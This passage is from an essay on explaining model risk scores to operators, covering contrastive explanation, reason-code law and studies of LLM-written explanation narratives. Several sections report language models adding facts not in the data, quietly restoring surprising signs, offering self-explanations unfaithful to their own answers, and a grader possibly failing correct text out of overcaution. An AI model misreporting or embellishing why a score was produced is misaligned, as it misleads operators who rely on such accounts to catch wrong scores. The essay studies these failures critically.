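Factor A meets the first two conditions, because without it the new patient's risk would be 4% and the last patient's 1%. It fails the third, because its value is "yes" for both patients. Factor B is "yes" for the new patient and "no" for the last one, and changing either value would change that patient's risk. The answer is therefore the pair "B = yes, B = no". A "rather than" question has no second case, so the definition instead requires a change to the first case that would have made Q true.

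Miller proves that swapping in the values from the other side of the pair produces the other outcome. Here, changing the new patient's B to "no" gives 5%. Anyone who can run the model can check this, so a contrastive answer can be exactly faithful to the model while describing very little of it.

An explanation must also tell its reader something new. The definition represents the reader's knowledge as the set of situations she considers possible, and the explanation must state something that is true in some of them and false in others. Joyce's GP already knows that Joyce has trouble swallowing, so she learns nothing from being told it. But she may not know how much this affects the model's score. A more general version of the definition covers this case by allowing the explanation to be a statement about the model.

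The fourth condition requires the answer to include every difference that mattered. Two real patients could easily differ on nine of QCancer's 15 factors, so the answer could have nine parts. Lipton saw that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so a comparison patient should be very like the patient in question. Miller cites a study by Wang and others in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

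He concedes that it is hard to argue that any particular definition of this kind is correct, but he can show that his is consistent and has properties that philosophers commonly expect.

### A few causes out of many

A good contrast can still leave many causes, but people mention only one or two. The psychologist Denis Hilton mapped the causal chain in a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes. Much of the research Miller reviews is about which causes people pick.

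People tend to pick abnormal causes when they explain an event. Hilton and Slugoski use the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles have sound seals. Kahneman and Tversky found the same preference using a story about a car accident. In one version the victim took an unusual route home, and in the other he took his normal route but left early. When people completed a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to undo the unusual detail in the version they had read.

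What counts as abnormal depends on who the patient is compared with. Among a GP's patients, new difficulty swallowing is unusual and being 65 is not. In a hospital clinic for people with swallowing problems, everyone has the symptom, so it doesn't explain why one patient's score is higher than another's, and smoking 20 cigarettes a day might be worth mentioning instead. The best explanation might therefore differ between the two places even if the model and each factor's contribution to the score were the same.

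People also like explanations that are simple and fit what they already believe. The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence holds that people accept explanations more readily if these agree with their prior beliefs, and that, other things being equal, better explanations cite fewer causes and account for more events. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this with a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight and suffers from fatigue and nausea. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had both mononucleosis and a stomach virus.

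The psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out that this preference might be good reasoning. If all four conditions are about equally likely, one of them is far more probable than three at once. She therefore ran similar experiments in which she told some participants how common each disease was, so they could work out that the separate causes were together more likely than the single one. The preference for the single cause weakened but did not disappear. People switched only when the separate causes were much more likely.

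Lombrozo's participants had to guess at an unknown cause, whereas a program that explains a score can calculate how the model produced it. Miller similarly notes that when a system explains its own decisions, the causes are known with certainty. People's preference for simple explanations is therefore a reason to mention fewer of a score's true causes, but not to replace them with a simpler false one.

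### Causes, probabilities and a score that is a probability

Suppose a student asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Miller says she won't be satisfied to hear that most students scored around 50%. It would be better for the teacher to add why most of them did, and better still to explain what the student got wrong. Miller claims more generally that statistical generalisations are poor explanations of a particular event unless the cause is also given.

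This makes risk scores awkward to explain, because they are probabilities that models produce from statistical patterns. Miller takes a helpful distinction from Josephson and Josephson. If all the balls in a bag are red, that explains why someone who reached into the bag pulled out a red ball. It doesn't explain why a particular ball is red, which must be because somebody painted it. Similarly, "About 32 in 100 patients with this record turn out to have cancer" is a reasonable answer to why a well-calibrated model gives Joyce 31.9%, but a poor answer to why she might have cancer.

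*Contrastive Explanation* makes a similar point about the program that sorts pictures. An animal's genes make it a spider, not its eight legs, but the legs cause the program to output "spider", so the definition can treat them as causes of the output. Difficulty swallowing can be treated as a cause of Joyce's score in the same way.

A text about a risk score can therefore keep its numbers and still follow Miller's finding. The reader needs both Joyce's 31.9% and the 3% threshold, because they are the two sides of the contrast. The finding applies to the reason given after "because", which should be a fact about Joyce rather than a coefficient or a frequency.

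Because people prefer causal explanations, readers will want a mechanism, but QCancer does not contain one. A writer could add that a tumour can narrow the gullet. This medical fact is useful to a patient, but it is not part of QCancer's calculation, and a text that does not separate the two misreports how the score was produced.

### What the reader already knows

Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened and then tells someone. The second stage is a conversation and follows the rules of conversation. Hilton takes these rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who grouped them under four headings, or maxims. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Quantity means giving as much information as the other person needs and no more. Relation means being relevant. Manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

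The list under Joyce's score breaks the maxim of manner with its decimal places and ambiguous percentages, and the maxim of quantity with details that a GP deciding on a referral doesn't need.

Slugoski and others found that people adjust explanations to their listener. They gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Some participants believed this listener already knew about George's character, and others believed the listener knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to mention a cause they thought the listener did not know.

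Irrelevant information can make people's judgements worse as well as waste their time. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student called David studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David raised the predictions for 3 hours and lowered those for 31. This dilution effect disappeared in a further study, when the researchers told people that the facts had been picked at random. Apparently people assume that whatever someone tells them must matter. A GP who reads about BMI and appetite might likewise give less weight to the difficulty swallowing. The effect could be smaller for risk scores, because an operator already has the model's total and doesn't need to form one from the facts.

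Miller wants explanations to be interactive, since one text can't cover every question. He imagines a person who asks the picture program why it chose "spider" instead of "beetle", and hears that the animal has eight legs. The person then asks how the program counted the legs, where it got the fact that spiders have eight, and why it didn't choose "octopus". The answers come from the picture, the training data and the purpose of the program. An operator could similarly ask whether the record behind a risk score is right, what data the developers used, and which patients the model is meant for. Miller also warns that a system which explains every decision without being asked may become distracting, because users need fewer explanations as they get to know it. This seems especially likely for a fraud analyst who reads hundreds of scores a day.

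### A text for Joyce Acorn

A text that followed Miller's findings might read:

> The model puts Joyce's risk at 32%, well above the 3% threshold for referral. The main reason is her difficulty swallowing. Without it, and with everything else the same, the model would give about 1%.

The explanation uses the threshold as its foil, which a GP deciding on a referral is likely to have in mind. It names the unusual fact, and no other single change in Rago and colleagues' list would bring Joyce below 3%. It leaves out BMI, appetite, the nine factors on which she matches the baseline patient, and her age and smoking, which the GP knows about and would not find surprising. Each sentence in the explanation is true of the model.

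The omissions can still mislead, because by the maxim of quantity a reader may conclude that whatever the text leaves out matters little. With Joyce's age set to 40 and everything else the same, the model would give 3.2%, a tenth of her actual score. A GP who concluded from the text that difficulty swallowing is what counts would badly overestimate the model's score for a 40-year-old smoker with the same symptoms. The short answer in the two-factor example has the same weakness. "Because this patient has B" is correct, but without A the risk would fall from 20% to 4%, and A might be the factor that the operator can do something about.

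An experiment that Miller describes also counts against leaving out too much. Kulesza and others gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they included all the causes). People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both sound and complete, although these took more effort. Their least favourite explanations were sound but incomplete, like Miller's short text, and these also led to more requests for clarification. Miller could reply that conversation is meant to handle such requests, but the operator would then need something that can answer them, which a printed sentence under a score cannot do.

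### What people accept and what is true

Most of the research behind Miller's account describes which explanations people give, prefer and believe. Those explanations aren't necessarily true or helpful for making decisions. Miller partly agrees, because he holds that a good explanation must be true, or at least likely, but that this isn't enough, as the oxygen in the Challenger example shows.

Elsewhere Miller goes further than this allows. He writes that when a system explains itself to win a person's trust, persuading the person that the decision is right could in some cases matter more than conveying its true cause. A less likely explanation might then be better if it is more convincing and leads the person to act well. He recognises that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. This approach seems unsuitable for an operator, because whoever designs the text would have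 to know already that the score is right, and part of the operator's job is to catch wrong scores.

Coherence with prior beliefs raises a similar problem. A faithful statement about Joyce's BMI that contradicts the GP's beliefs is harder for the GP to accept than a false one that agrees with them.

The preferences that guide selection can also be unfair. People are more likely to treat an event as a cause if it was deliberate, controllable or socially inappropriate. In an experiment by McCloy and Byrne about a man who stopped several times on his way home, participants were more likely to blame his stop for a burger than a more respectable one, such as visiting his parents. Miller suggests that explanations may be more intuitive if they give priority to any factors in the model that record intentional acts. In child protection, this would put a parent's missed appointments ahead of the family's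 low income, even if income had moved the score more. The explanation would be easier to accept, but it would make the parent look more to blame than the model's calculation warrants.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, and the ratings fell after people tried to explain in writing how the devices worked. A short, familiar explanation could easily produce the same feeling of understanding, so an operator's report that a text was clear is weak evidence that she could say what the model did.

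Miller takes a partial answer to this from Walton, who proposed that an explainer should finish by testing the listener's understanding. Walton wants the listener to answer new questions, not just repeat the explanation. Joyce's GP, for example, could be asked what score the model would give the same patient at age 40. A busy clinic is unlikely to test its doctors after every score, but researchers can do so in an experiment.

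### When nobody states the contrast

Operators rarely say what they are comparing a score with. In a simpler example that Miller borrows, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it. "Because she was hot" answers the first question well, but it is a bad answer if the person was wondering why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is a reason to do either.

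Lipton showed that reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?", the obvious default, amounts to asking for all the causes of P. Miller offers several other ways to identify the foil. A system can ask the operator, or try to infer the foil from gestures or gaze. It can also assume that the operator is comparing the case with a normal one. His example is a test for glaucoma, an eye disease, where the explanation would compare the patient with typical people who do not have it.

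A normal case is easy to define but may not be the comparison the operator has in mind. Joyce's baseline, a healthy woman of 40, is a normal case, and few GPs would be surprised that Joyce's risk is higher. A published guideline is probably a better source of foils, since a GP who knows it will have some expectation of what should happen.

### An experiment with predicted contrasts

Another way to find the foil is to predict what the person would have decided alone. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They recruited 800 American adults online and kept 628 for the analysis. Each participant read descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each one. Participants completed 5 cases without help, then 14 in which most groups had a computer's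 suggestion, and then 5 more without help to measure what they had learned.

One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The computer suggested Pilates. The ordinary version of the explanation, which the researchers call unilateral, gave every reason for Pilates: its intensity suits her, it serves both her goals, and people often do it indoors in groups, as she prefers. In the contrastive version, participants first read that many people would choose resistance training, and then that resistance training may build more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility. This version left out the reasons that did not distinguish the two activities.

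The researchers predicted the popular choice with a model fitted to the answers of earlier participants who had no help. Another group saw the same kind of text with a foil that the program picked at random. A further group chose an exercise before seeing the text, which compared the computer's suggestion with their own choice. Participants whose choice matched the suggestion got the ordinary explanation. The last group had no help. GPT-4 wrote the texts, but the researchers' own models calculated the differences it described.

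| Group | Correct in the 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random choice | not given here | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 57% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 47% |

The researchers' prediction about accuracy covered only the contrasts with the predicted choice and with the person's own choice, and neither group's accuracy differed significantly from that of the ordinary group. The contrast with the predicted choice did improve learning, with that group getting 47% right afterwards and the ordinary group 39%. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or less than half a question out of five.

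The evidence that the contrast has to be the right one is weaker. Contrasts with the predicted choice did better than contrasts with a random choice, but the difference was only marginally significant. A bigger problem for Miller's account is that a contrast with the person's own choice, which is the true foil, did not teach significantly more than the ordinary explanation. One possible reason is that people who agreed with the computer saw no contrast. Another is that the predicted foil was always a common mistake, so people may have learned from the text to avoid common mistakes, including ones they had not been about to make.

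Contrast did not make people less likely to follow bad advice. The computer was wrong in 4 of the 14 cases, and both the ordinary group and the group with the predicted contrast followed it in 58% of those. Buçinca and colleagues point out that when the computer was wrong, the alternative in the text was even worse, so the comparison made the wrong suggestion look good. Among the people who had help, how competent they felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, as one would expect from the illusion of explanatory depth.

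The researchers also removed participants who got fewer than 20% of answers right, but only from the groups with help. This biases any comparison with the group without help, but matters less for comparisons among the groups with help. The researchers tested only one task, with members of the public, and measured learning immediately afterwards.

They expect contrast to be most useful when there are many options, because the foil is less obvious. A GP deciding whether to refer Joyce has only two options, and can probably guess that the alternative to a high score is a low one. The experiment also had no group that saw the computer's suggestion without an explanation, so we cannot tell whether people would have learned as much from the suggestion alone.

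## Explanation as a written account of the factors

Most systems that turn a score into prose, including Buçinca and colleagues', use one part to select the factors that matter and another to describe them in words. Either part can introduce errors. Lenders have the longest experience with such texts because, since the 1970s, United States law has required them to give reasons for refusals.

### Reason codes

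A reason code is a short standard phrase, such as "length of residence", for a factor that counted against an applicant. A lender using a scorecard finds the codes by working out where the applicant lost points. In a made-up example, an applicant has 60 points and needs 110.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Lost against the maximum | Average of those who just passed | Lost against that average |
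|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 10 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Payment record | 30 | 60 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 40 | 20 | 35 | 15 |

She lost the most points on time at her address when compared with a perfect applicant, but the fewest when compared with people who only just got a loan, because most of them had moved recently too. If there were only three factors, the lender could list them all, but with fifteen factors and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison determines which ones she hears about. This is again the problem of choosing a baseline. On Miller's account, the people who just passed are fairly clearly the better comparison, because the applicant wants to know why the lender refused her and accepted others.

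A complex model does not assign points to each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method to choose the reasons. Any flaws in that method can make the reasons wrong too.

### What the law asks for

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, if the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. To identify the reasons, the lender may compare the applicant's points with the average for people at or just above the pass mark, with the average for all applicants, or use another method that gives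 substantially similar results.

These rules require the lender to report its reasons faithfully, but they require little else. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is therefore a lawful reason, although it doesn't tell the applicant whether she has lived at her address for too short a time or how long would be enough.

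In circulars on complex algorithms issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its model, and can't pick the nearest phrase on the sample form if it isn't the real reason. The Bureau can withdraw guidance much more easily than a regulation, and in May 2025 it withdrew dozens of guidance documents. But lenders' duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not the circulars.

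In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. Statements of this kind are the easiest to check against a model. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

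The ruling interprets a regulation that already applies. It is less clear when Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will apply. The article gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, but only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The Act as adopted applied the article from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same list, so whether it applies in the meantime is open to argument.

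None of these laws requires a story. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) cite the GDPR's requirement for clear and plain language as a reason to have language models write explanations. But a lender can also write plainly using a fixed sentence.

### Templates and data-to-text

Programs that write prose from tables of data are much older than today's language models. They have written weather forecasts and summaries of records from neonatal intensive care. *Building Applied Natural Language Generation Systems*, a 1997 paper by Reiter and Dale, describes the tasks such a program has to perform: selecting the content, putting it in order, deciding which facts can share a sentence, choosing the words, and getting the grammar right.

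For a risk score, a developer could write a rule that drops every factor contributing less than one percentage point. Another rule could put the factors that raised the score before those that lowered it, largest first. A third could join neighbouring factors with "and". The wording might be as simple as "[Factor] raised the risk by [number] points."

Choosing words is difficult because people can mean different things by the same phrase. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (2005), Reiter and colleagues studied how human forecasters wrote and found that "by evening" meant about six o'clock to some forecasters and midnight to others. A program can use the phrase with one fixed meaning. In explanations of scores, "slightly", "high" and "mainly" are ambiguous in the same way, and a developer could define each of them as a range of numbers.

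A template's great advantage is that it can be checked once, because the same input always produces the same text. If a rule reverses a sign, it does so every time, so a test will probably catch it. But a badly worded template, like the one behind Joyce Acorn's list, can mislead every reader. Templates also work poorly in cases nobody foresaw, and they don't include reasons why a factor might matter unless someone writes them in.

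### Stories from SHAP values

Martens and colleagues wanted the missing "why". Their system, XAIstories, gives a language model the output of an explanation method and asks for a narrative. They trained random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, on three datasets: football matches, school results and German loan applications. For each case they calculated SHAP values and then gave GPT-4 a prompt with four parts:

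1. a description of the dataset and its factors;
2. an account of how SHAP works, with the model's prediction and whether it had turned out to be correct;
3. a request for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made the prediction, using the largest SHAP values, in at most eight sentences with a summary at the end;
4. a table of the person's factors with their values and SHAP values.

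An operator with a new case couldn't fill in the second part, because nobody knows yet whether the prediction is correct. The third part requires plausibility, so GPT-4 has to make sense of the SHAP values as well as use them, without any information about why the random forest learned what it did.

A narrative can identify the most important factor correctly and still get other facts wrong. In one sample credit narrative, the applicant is a 27-year-old unemployed man who rents his home and wants to borrow 750 Deutschmarks. The narrative correctly states that his overdrawn account counted most against him. It also states that he lives in his own house, that he has "a significant savings amount less than 100 DM", and that he recently took out the loan he is applying for. Martens and colleagues printed the first text they got for each example rather than the best one, so this example was not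 chosen for its errors. It appears in a paper about how well such narratives work, and anyone reading it quickly could miss the error about the house.

In a narrative about a pupil who the model predicted would fail mathematics, GPT-4 began by writing that the pupil "has been going through a challenging time" and suggested that poor health could be affecting the pupil's concentration. The table does list poor health, but GPT-4 added the challenging time and the loss of concentration. Five of the data scientists who reviewed the narratives objected to such additions, which one called "postulating beyond the facts".

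Most readers liked the narratives, but that is weak evidence that the narratives are faithful. Martens and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain why an image classifier had mislabelled pictures. People found its explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time when GPT-4 was given the part of the picture that had affected the label, and 66.8% of the time when it had to guess.

### One case in three forms

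Suppose the score in the two-factor example is a risk of default on a loan. Factor A is a missed payment in the past year, and factor B is a credit card close to its limit. This applicant has both, so the risk is 20% and the Shapley values are 10 points for the missed payment and 9 for the card.

As reason codes, the explanation is:

> Missed payment in past year. Card balance close to limit.

A template might produce:

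> The model estimates a 20% risk of default, compared with 1% for an applicant with neither factor. The missed payment accounts for 10 percentage points of the difference and the card balance for 9.

A language model might write something like this:

> This applicant appears to be under financial strain. The most important factor is a missed payment in the past year, since people who miss one payment often miss another. Their credit card is also close to its limit, which leaves little room for unexpected bills. Together, these make default much more likely than either would alone.

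| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The missed payment and the card raised the score | The attributions |
| The missed payment contributed most | The attributions, though only by 10 points to 9 |
| Together they raise the risk much more than either alone | The model, but not the attributions |
| The applicant is under financial strain | Added by the writer |
| People who miss one payment often miss another | Added by the writer |
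| A full card leaves little room for unexpected bills | Added by the writer |

The additions may well be true of borrowers in general, but they are not findings about this model or this applicant, who may have missed the payment because a bank transfer failed.

The claim about the two problems together is true, because the model gives 5% for the missed payment alone and 4% for the card alone. But a writer who has only the attributions can't know this. A model in which the missed payment always added 10 points and the card always added 9 would produce the same two attributions, so the language model's claim would be a correct guess. The template can also mislead, even though it adds nothing. A reader who sees that the card accounts for 9 points would expect the risk to fall to 11% if the applicant paid it off, but the model would give 5%.

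### A narrator and a grader

A lender that produced thousands of these texts could not have a person check each one. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used one language model as a narrator and another as a grader, both running on GPT-4o. The narrator receives a sentence about what the model being explained predicts and a list of the factors with the largest contributions. Each item gives the factor's name, value and SHAP value, as in "second floor square feet, 983, 16,217". The narrator may also receive a few sample narratives so that it can copy the style users want.

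The grader scores each text for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Accuracy is 1 if every value, contribution and direction in the text matches the list, and 0 otherwise, so a text can leave factors out and still be accurate. Completeness is 2 if the text mentions all the listed factors with their values and directions, 1 if it mentions all the factors but omits some values or directions, and 0 if any factor is missing. Fluency runs from 0 to 4 and measures how closely the style matches the samples, not how easy the text is to read. A formula calculates conciseness from the number of words. If the limit is 15 words per factor, a text about two factors gets 4 points at 30 words, 2 at 45 and none at 60. Zytek and colleagues then rescaled accuracy and completeness so that every measure counted for up to 4 points.

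They had planned a middle grade for accuracy, "accurate but misleading", but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. The decision is understandable, but that grade would fit the credit card template.

To test the grader, the researchers wrote 50 narratives with known errors and known correct statements, and adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with their labels at least 95% of the time. On accuracy, it agreed with their labels for 96% of the narratives, passing one of the 16 inaccurate ones and failing one of the 34 accurate ones. Because they tuned the instructions on the same 50 narratives, the grader would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

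Without samples, the narrator got full marks for accuracy and completeness, but only 2.5 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. With five hand-written samples, fluency rose to 3.6 and conciseness to 3.7, while accuracy fell to 3.1, which means the grader failed about 22% of the texts. The best mixture was one hand-written sample and three that the system had generated and the grader had approved. It scored at least 3.7 on all four measures.

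Accuracy varied by dataset, and was zero on one about malicious PDF files. The narrator had copied phrases such as "larger file size" from the samples, and Zytek and colleagues think the grader may have marked these wrong because it had no information about how large files usually are. The accuracy scores they give for the nine datasets under their two best settings average about 3.2, but their overall table reports 3.8 for each of those settings.

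In a dataset about mushrooms, the grader, GPT-4o, failed a text saying that a lack of odour and broad gills made the mushroom more likely to be poisonous, even though this matched the SHAP values. Zytek and colleagues wonder whether safety training had made GPT-4o overcautious. Another possibility is that it had learned that odourless mushrooms in this well-known dataset are mostly edible, and graded the text against that fact rather than the listed SHAP values.

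A smaller language model, Mistral-7B, scored 3.9 for fluency and 1.0 for accuracy, so its text read well but was usually wrong. Lukassen and colleagues cite research in which language models judged broad qualities of a text much as people did but were weaker at checking numbers. One of Zytek and colleagues' more practical ideas is to use the grader as a filter and show the ordinary chart whenever a text fails, but the filter is only as reliable as the grader's checks on the numbers.

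Later systems measure completeness by the size of the contributions the text covers. *NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical system's narratives cover 94.2% of the "SHAP mass", which is roughly the mentioned factors' share of all contributions, ignoring sign. In the loan example, a text that mentioned only the missed payment would cover 10 of 19 points, or 53%. This measure is better than counting factors when a model has many trivial ones, but it doesn't assess whether the text describes the factors correctly.

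### Prompts built on theories of explanation

Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) built *iLLuMinaTE*, a system based on Miller's account. It writes feedback for students in an online course after a neural network predicts whether they will pass or fail. The network uses 45 measures of behaviour from the first five weeks, such as how regularly students study and how often they pause videos. An attribution or counterfactual method first identifies the important measures. A language model then selects what to explain and writes a report. Given a second prompt, the model turns the report into short feedback, following Grice's maxims and research on teaching.

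For the selection step, Swamy and colleagues turned social-science theories into instructions. The prompt for "abnormal conditions" tells the language model to prefer causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control. The prompt for "relevance" tells it to choose causes that the student doesn't already know. The contrastive prompt asks for a comparison with what could have happened instead. (The system cannot look up what a student knows, so the relevance prompt asks the language model to guess.)

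They checked the reports with yes-or-no questions. One was whether the analysis rested solely on the attribution method's results, which is close to a test of faithfulness. Most prompts did well, but the basic contrastive prompt did badly. When the attributions came from LIME, only 45% of its reports passed. Asking for a comparison apparently encouraged the language model to add facts of its own. In another version of the prompt, the model first had to restate the question and so settle what it was comparing, and 98.5% of those reports passed.

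Three experts answered the questions for 315 reports. GPT-4o agreed with them on about 95% of the answers in a shared sample and then graded the rest, including reports it had written itself. The grades show how well the reports followed their instructions, not whether the theories are right or the reports help anyone.

Students strongly preferred these texts to the standard explanations. Swamy and colleagues also estimated how much students would gain by following the advice, but they did this by raising the relevant measures and rerunning a prediction model. If students who study regularly pass because they are more motivated, the model will predict a gain from regular study that may not occur.

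### How often the facts are wrong

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed a more exact test. A language model wrote a narrative about the four factors with the largest SHAP values. A second model read the narrative and extracted each factor's rank in importance, whether it raised or lowered the score, and its value. An ordinary program then compared these with the original table. Because the second model only extracts information, the test avoids some of Explingo's trouble with graders. It flagged all 60 narratives in which the researchers had deliberately put errors, and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct ones.

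They took 20 cases from each of the three datasets that Martens and colleagues used. People on the research team also wrote narratives from the same instructions. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of wrong entries over four runs.

| Writer | Wrong rank | Wrong sign | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5–9.6% | 1.3–1.7% | 1.3–3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2–12.1% | 1.2–1.7% | 1.6–1.8% |
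| Mistral Large | 13.3–16.2% | 0.4–1.7% | 1.1–1.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.1–18.0% | 3.8% | 0–0.6% |
| People | 3.4–6.4% | 2.5–2.9% | 4.6–6.7% |

People reversed signs more often than most of the language models did. The rank error counts overstate the problem, because swapping two factors counts as two errors and some narratives were only unclear about the order. A reversed sign is much more serious, because the operator then reads that a factor counted in the applicant's favour when it counted against him.

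Small error rates for each factor add up over a whole text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 narratives by a DeepSeek model, each covering four factors. On average, 90% of the ranks, 95.8% of the signs and 99% of the values were correct, yet 31 of the 100 texts contained at least one error. They chose the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement.

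They then added a loop in which a checker extracts the facts from each text, compares them with the SHAP table and reports any errors, and the narrator rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. (The checker found 30 faulty texts at the start, while the first count was 31.) They had expected better results from a version that also told the narrator how to fix each error, but it still left 9 faulty texts, or 8 when the advice was generated by simple rules.

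Another version included a program that checked for awkward transitions and other faults of style. It could help, for instance by flagging the word "slightly" in a sentence about the most important factor. But with this program included, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets. Readability and fidelity to the model can evidently conflict even when separate programs check for them.

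More than 3 faulty texts probably remain, because the same kind of checker guided the revisions and measured the result, and it would tend to miss the same errors both times. The scoring also treats a value as correct if the text says "many" instead of giving a number. The method checks narratives against SHAP values, so it depends on those values describing the model properly.

### Surprising signs and added reasons

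The language models rarely reversed signs when the tables mostly made sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also gave them tables in which the sign of every factor was reversed and the order of importance inverted. In such a table, scoring goals might make a team less likely to have the man of the match. A faithful account would report this, but the language models put back the original sign for 15% to 31% of the factors, depending on the model. In the school data, they did this most often for the number of classes a pupil had previously failed.

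These tables were much stranger than real ones usually are, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. The direction of the error is still worrying. If QCancer had learned something false about BMI, the surprising line in Joyce Acorn's list would be the operator's best clue. But that is the line a language model is most likely to make seem ordinary, and its text would then look more sensible than QCancer itself.

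The added reasons are even harder to check, because the SHAP table contains nothing to compare them with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. "Exercise is unhealthy", for example, has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". The measure worked well on 47 isolated statements that the researchers had made less reasonable by hand. It failed on reasons taken from narratives about the reversed tables. For two of the four language models that wrote the narratives, those reasons had lower perplexity than the originals, because the models had written plausible-sounding justifications for false facts.

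Some factors that a language model adds to a narrative could cause legal trouble. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests whether narratives differ in accuracy between social groups. The scoring models in the study never receive protected attributes, so these attributes have no SHAP value. If a narrative cites one as a factor, the language model added it. A US lender that sent such a narrative to an applicant would be giving a reason that its system had not scored.

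One remedy is to describe what the model did and then state, under a separate label, that missed payments often come before a default. Readers can then doubt the second statement without doubting the first. Zytek and colleagues hope that future systems will add such reasons, for example that older houses in an area sell for more because they were built with better materials. They think this could help people learn from surprising patterns. That could happen if someone investigates whether the reasons are true.

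### When the language model also gives the score

In the approach described so far, one model calculates the score and a language model describes it. An operator could instead paste a patient's record into a chatbot and ask for both a risk score and the reasons for it. The result can look the same, but it is not based on a table of contributions. A language model's account of its own answer is called a self-explanation.

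*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. The same question can produce different answers from one run to the next, so the paper warns against treating a single run as proof that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful.

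Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, had nine language models make predictions on 15 datasets, including loan applications, reoffending and diabetes, and rank the factors by importance. To compare these rankings with the models' behaviour, the researchers removed one factor at a time from every case and ranked the factors by how much the accuracy of the predictions fell. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

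On a dataset about income, the correlation between a model's stated ranking of the factors and the effects of removing them was 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.02 for GPT-4.1 mini and −0.54 for a small Mistral model. With only 14 factors, none of these differs reliably from zero. On the diabetes data, the same correlation was −0.10 for GPT-4.1 mini, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely each factor was associated with diabetes in the data. The ranking seems to reflect what generally predicts diabetes, so a reader would find it convincing even though it may have had little to do with the model's answers. A small DeepSeek model did much better on the same data, with a correlation of 0.95 between its stated ranking and the effects of removal.

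The test has weaknesses. Removing a factor can change many answers without changing the accuracy, if the new errors and corrections cancel out. For GPT-4.1 mini on the income data, removing any single factor made almost the same small difference, so the order that the model's ranking was supposed to match was mostly noise. The rankings also cover whole datasets, and a model that ranks factors poorly overall might still name the right factor for one patient.

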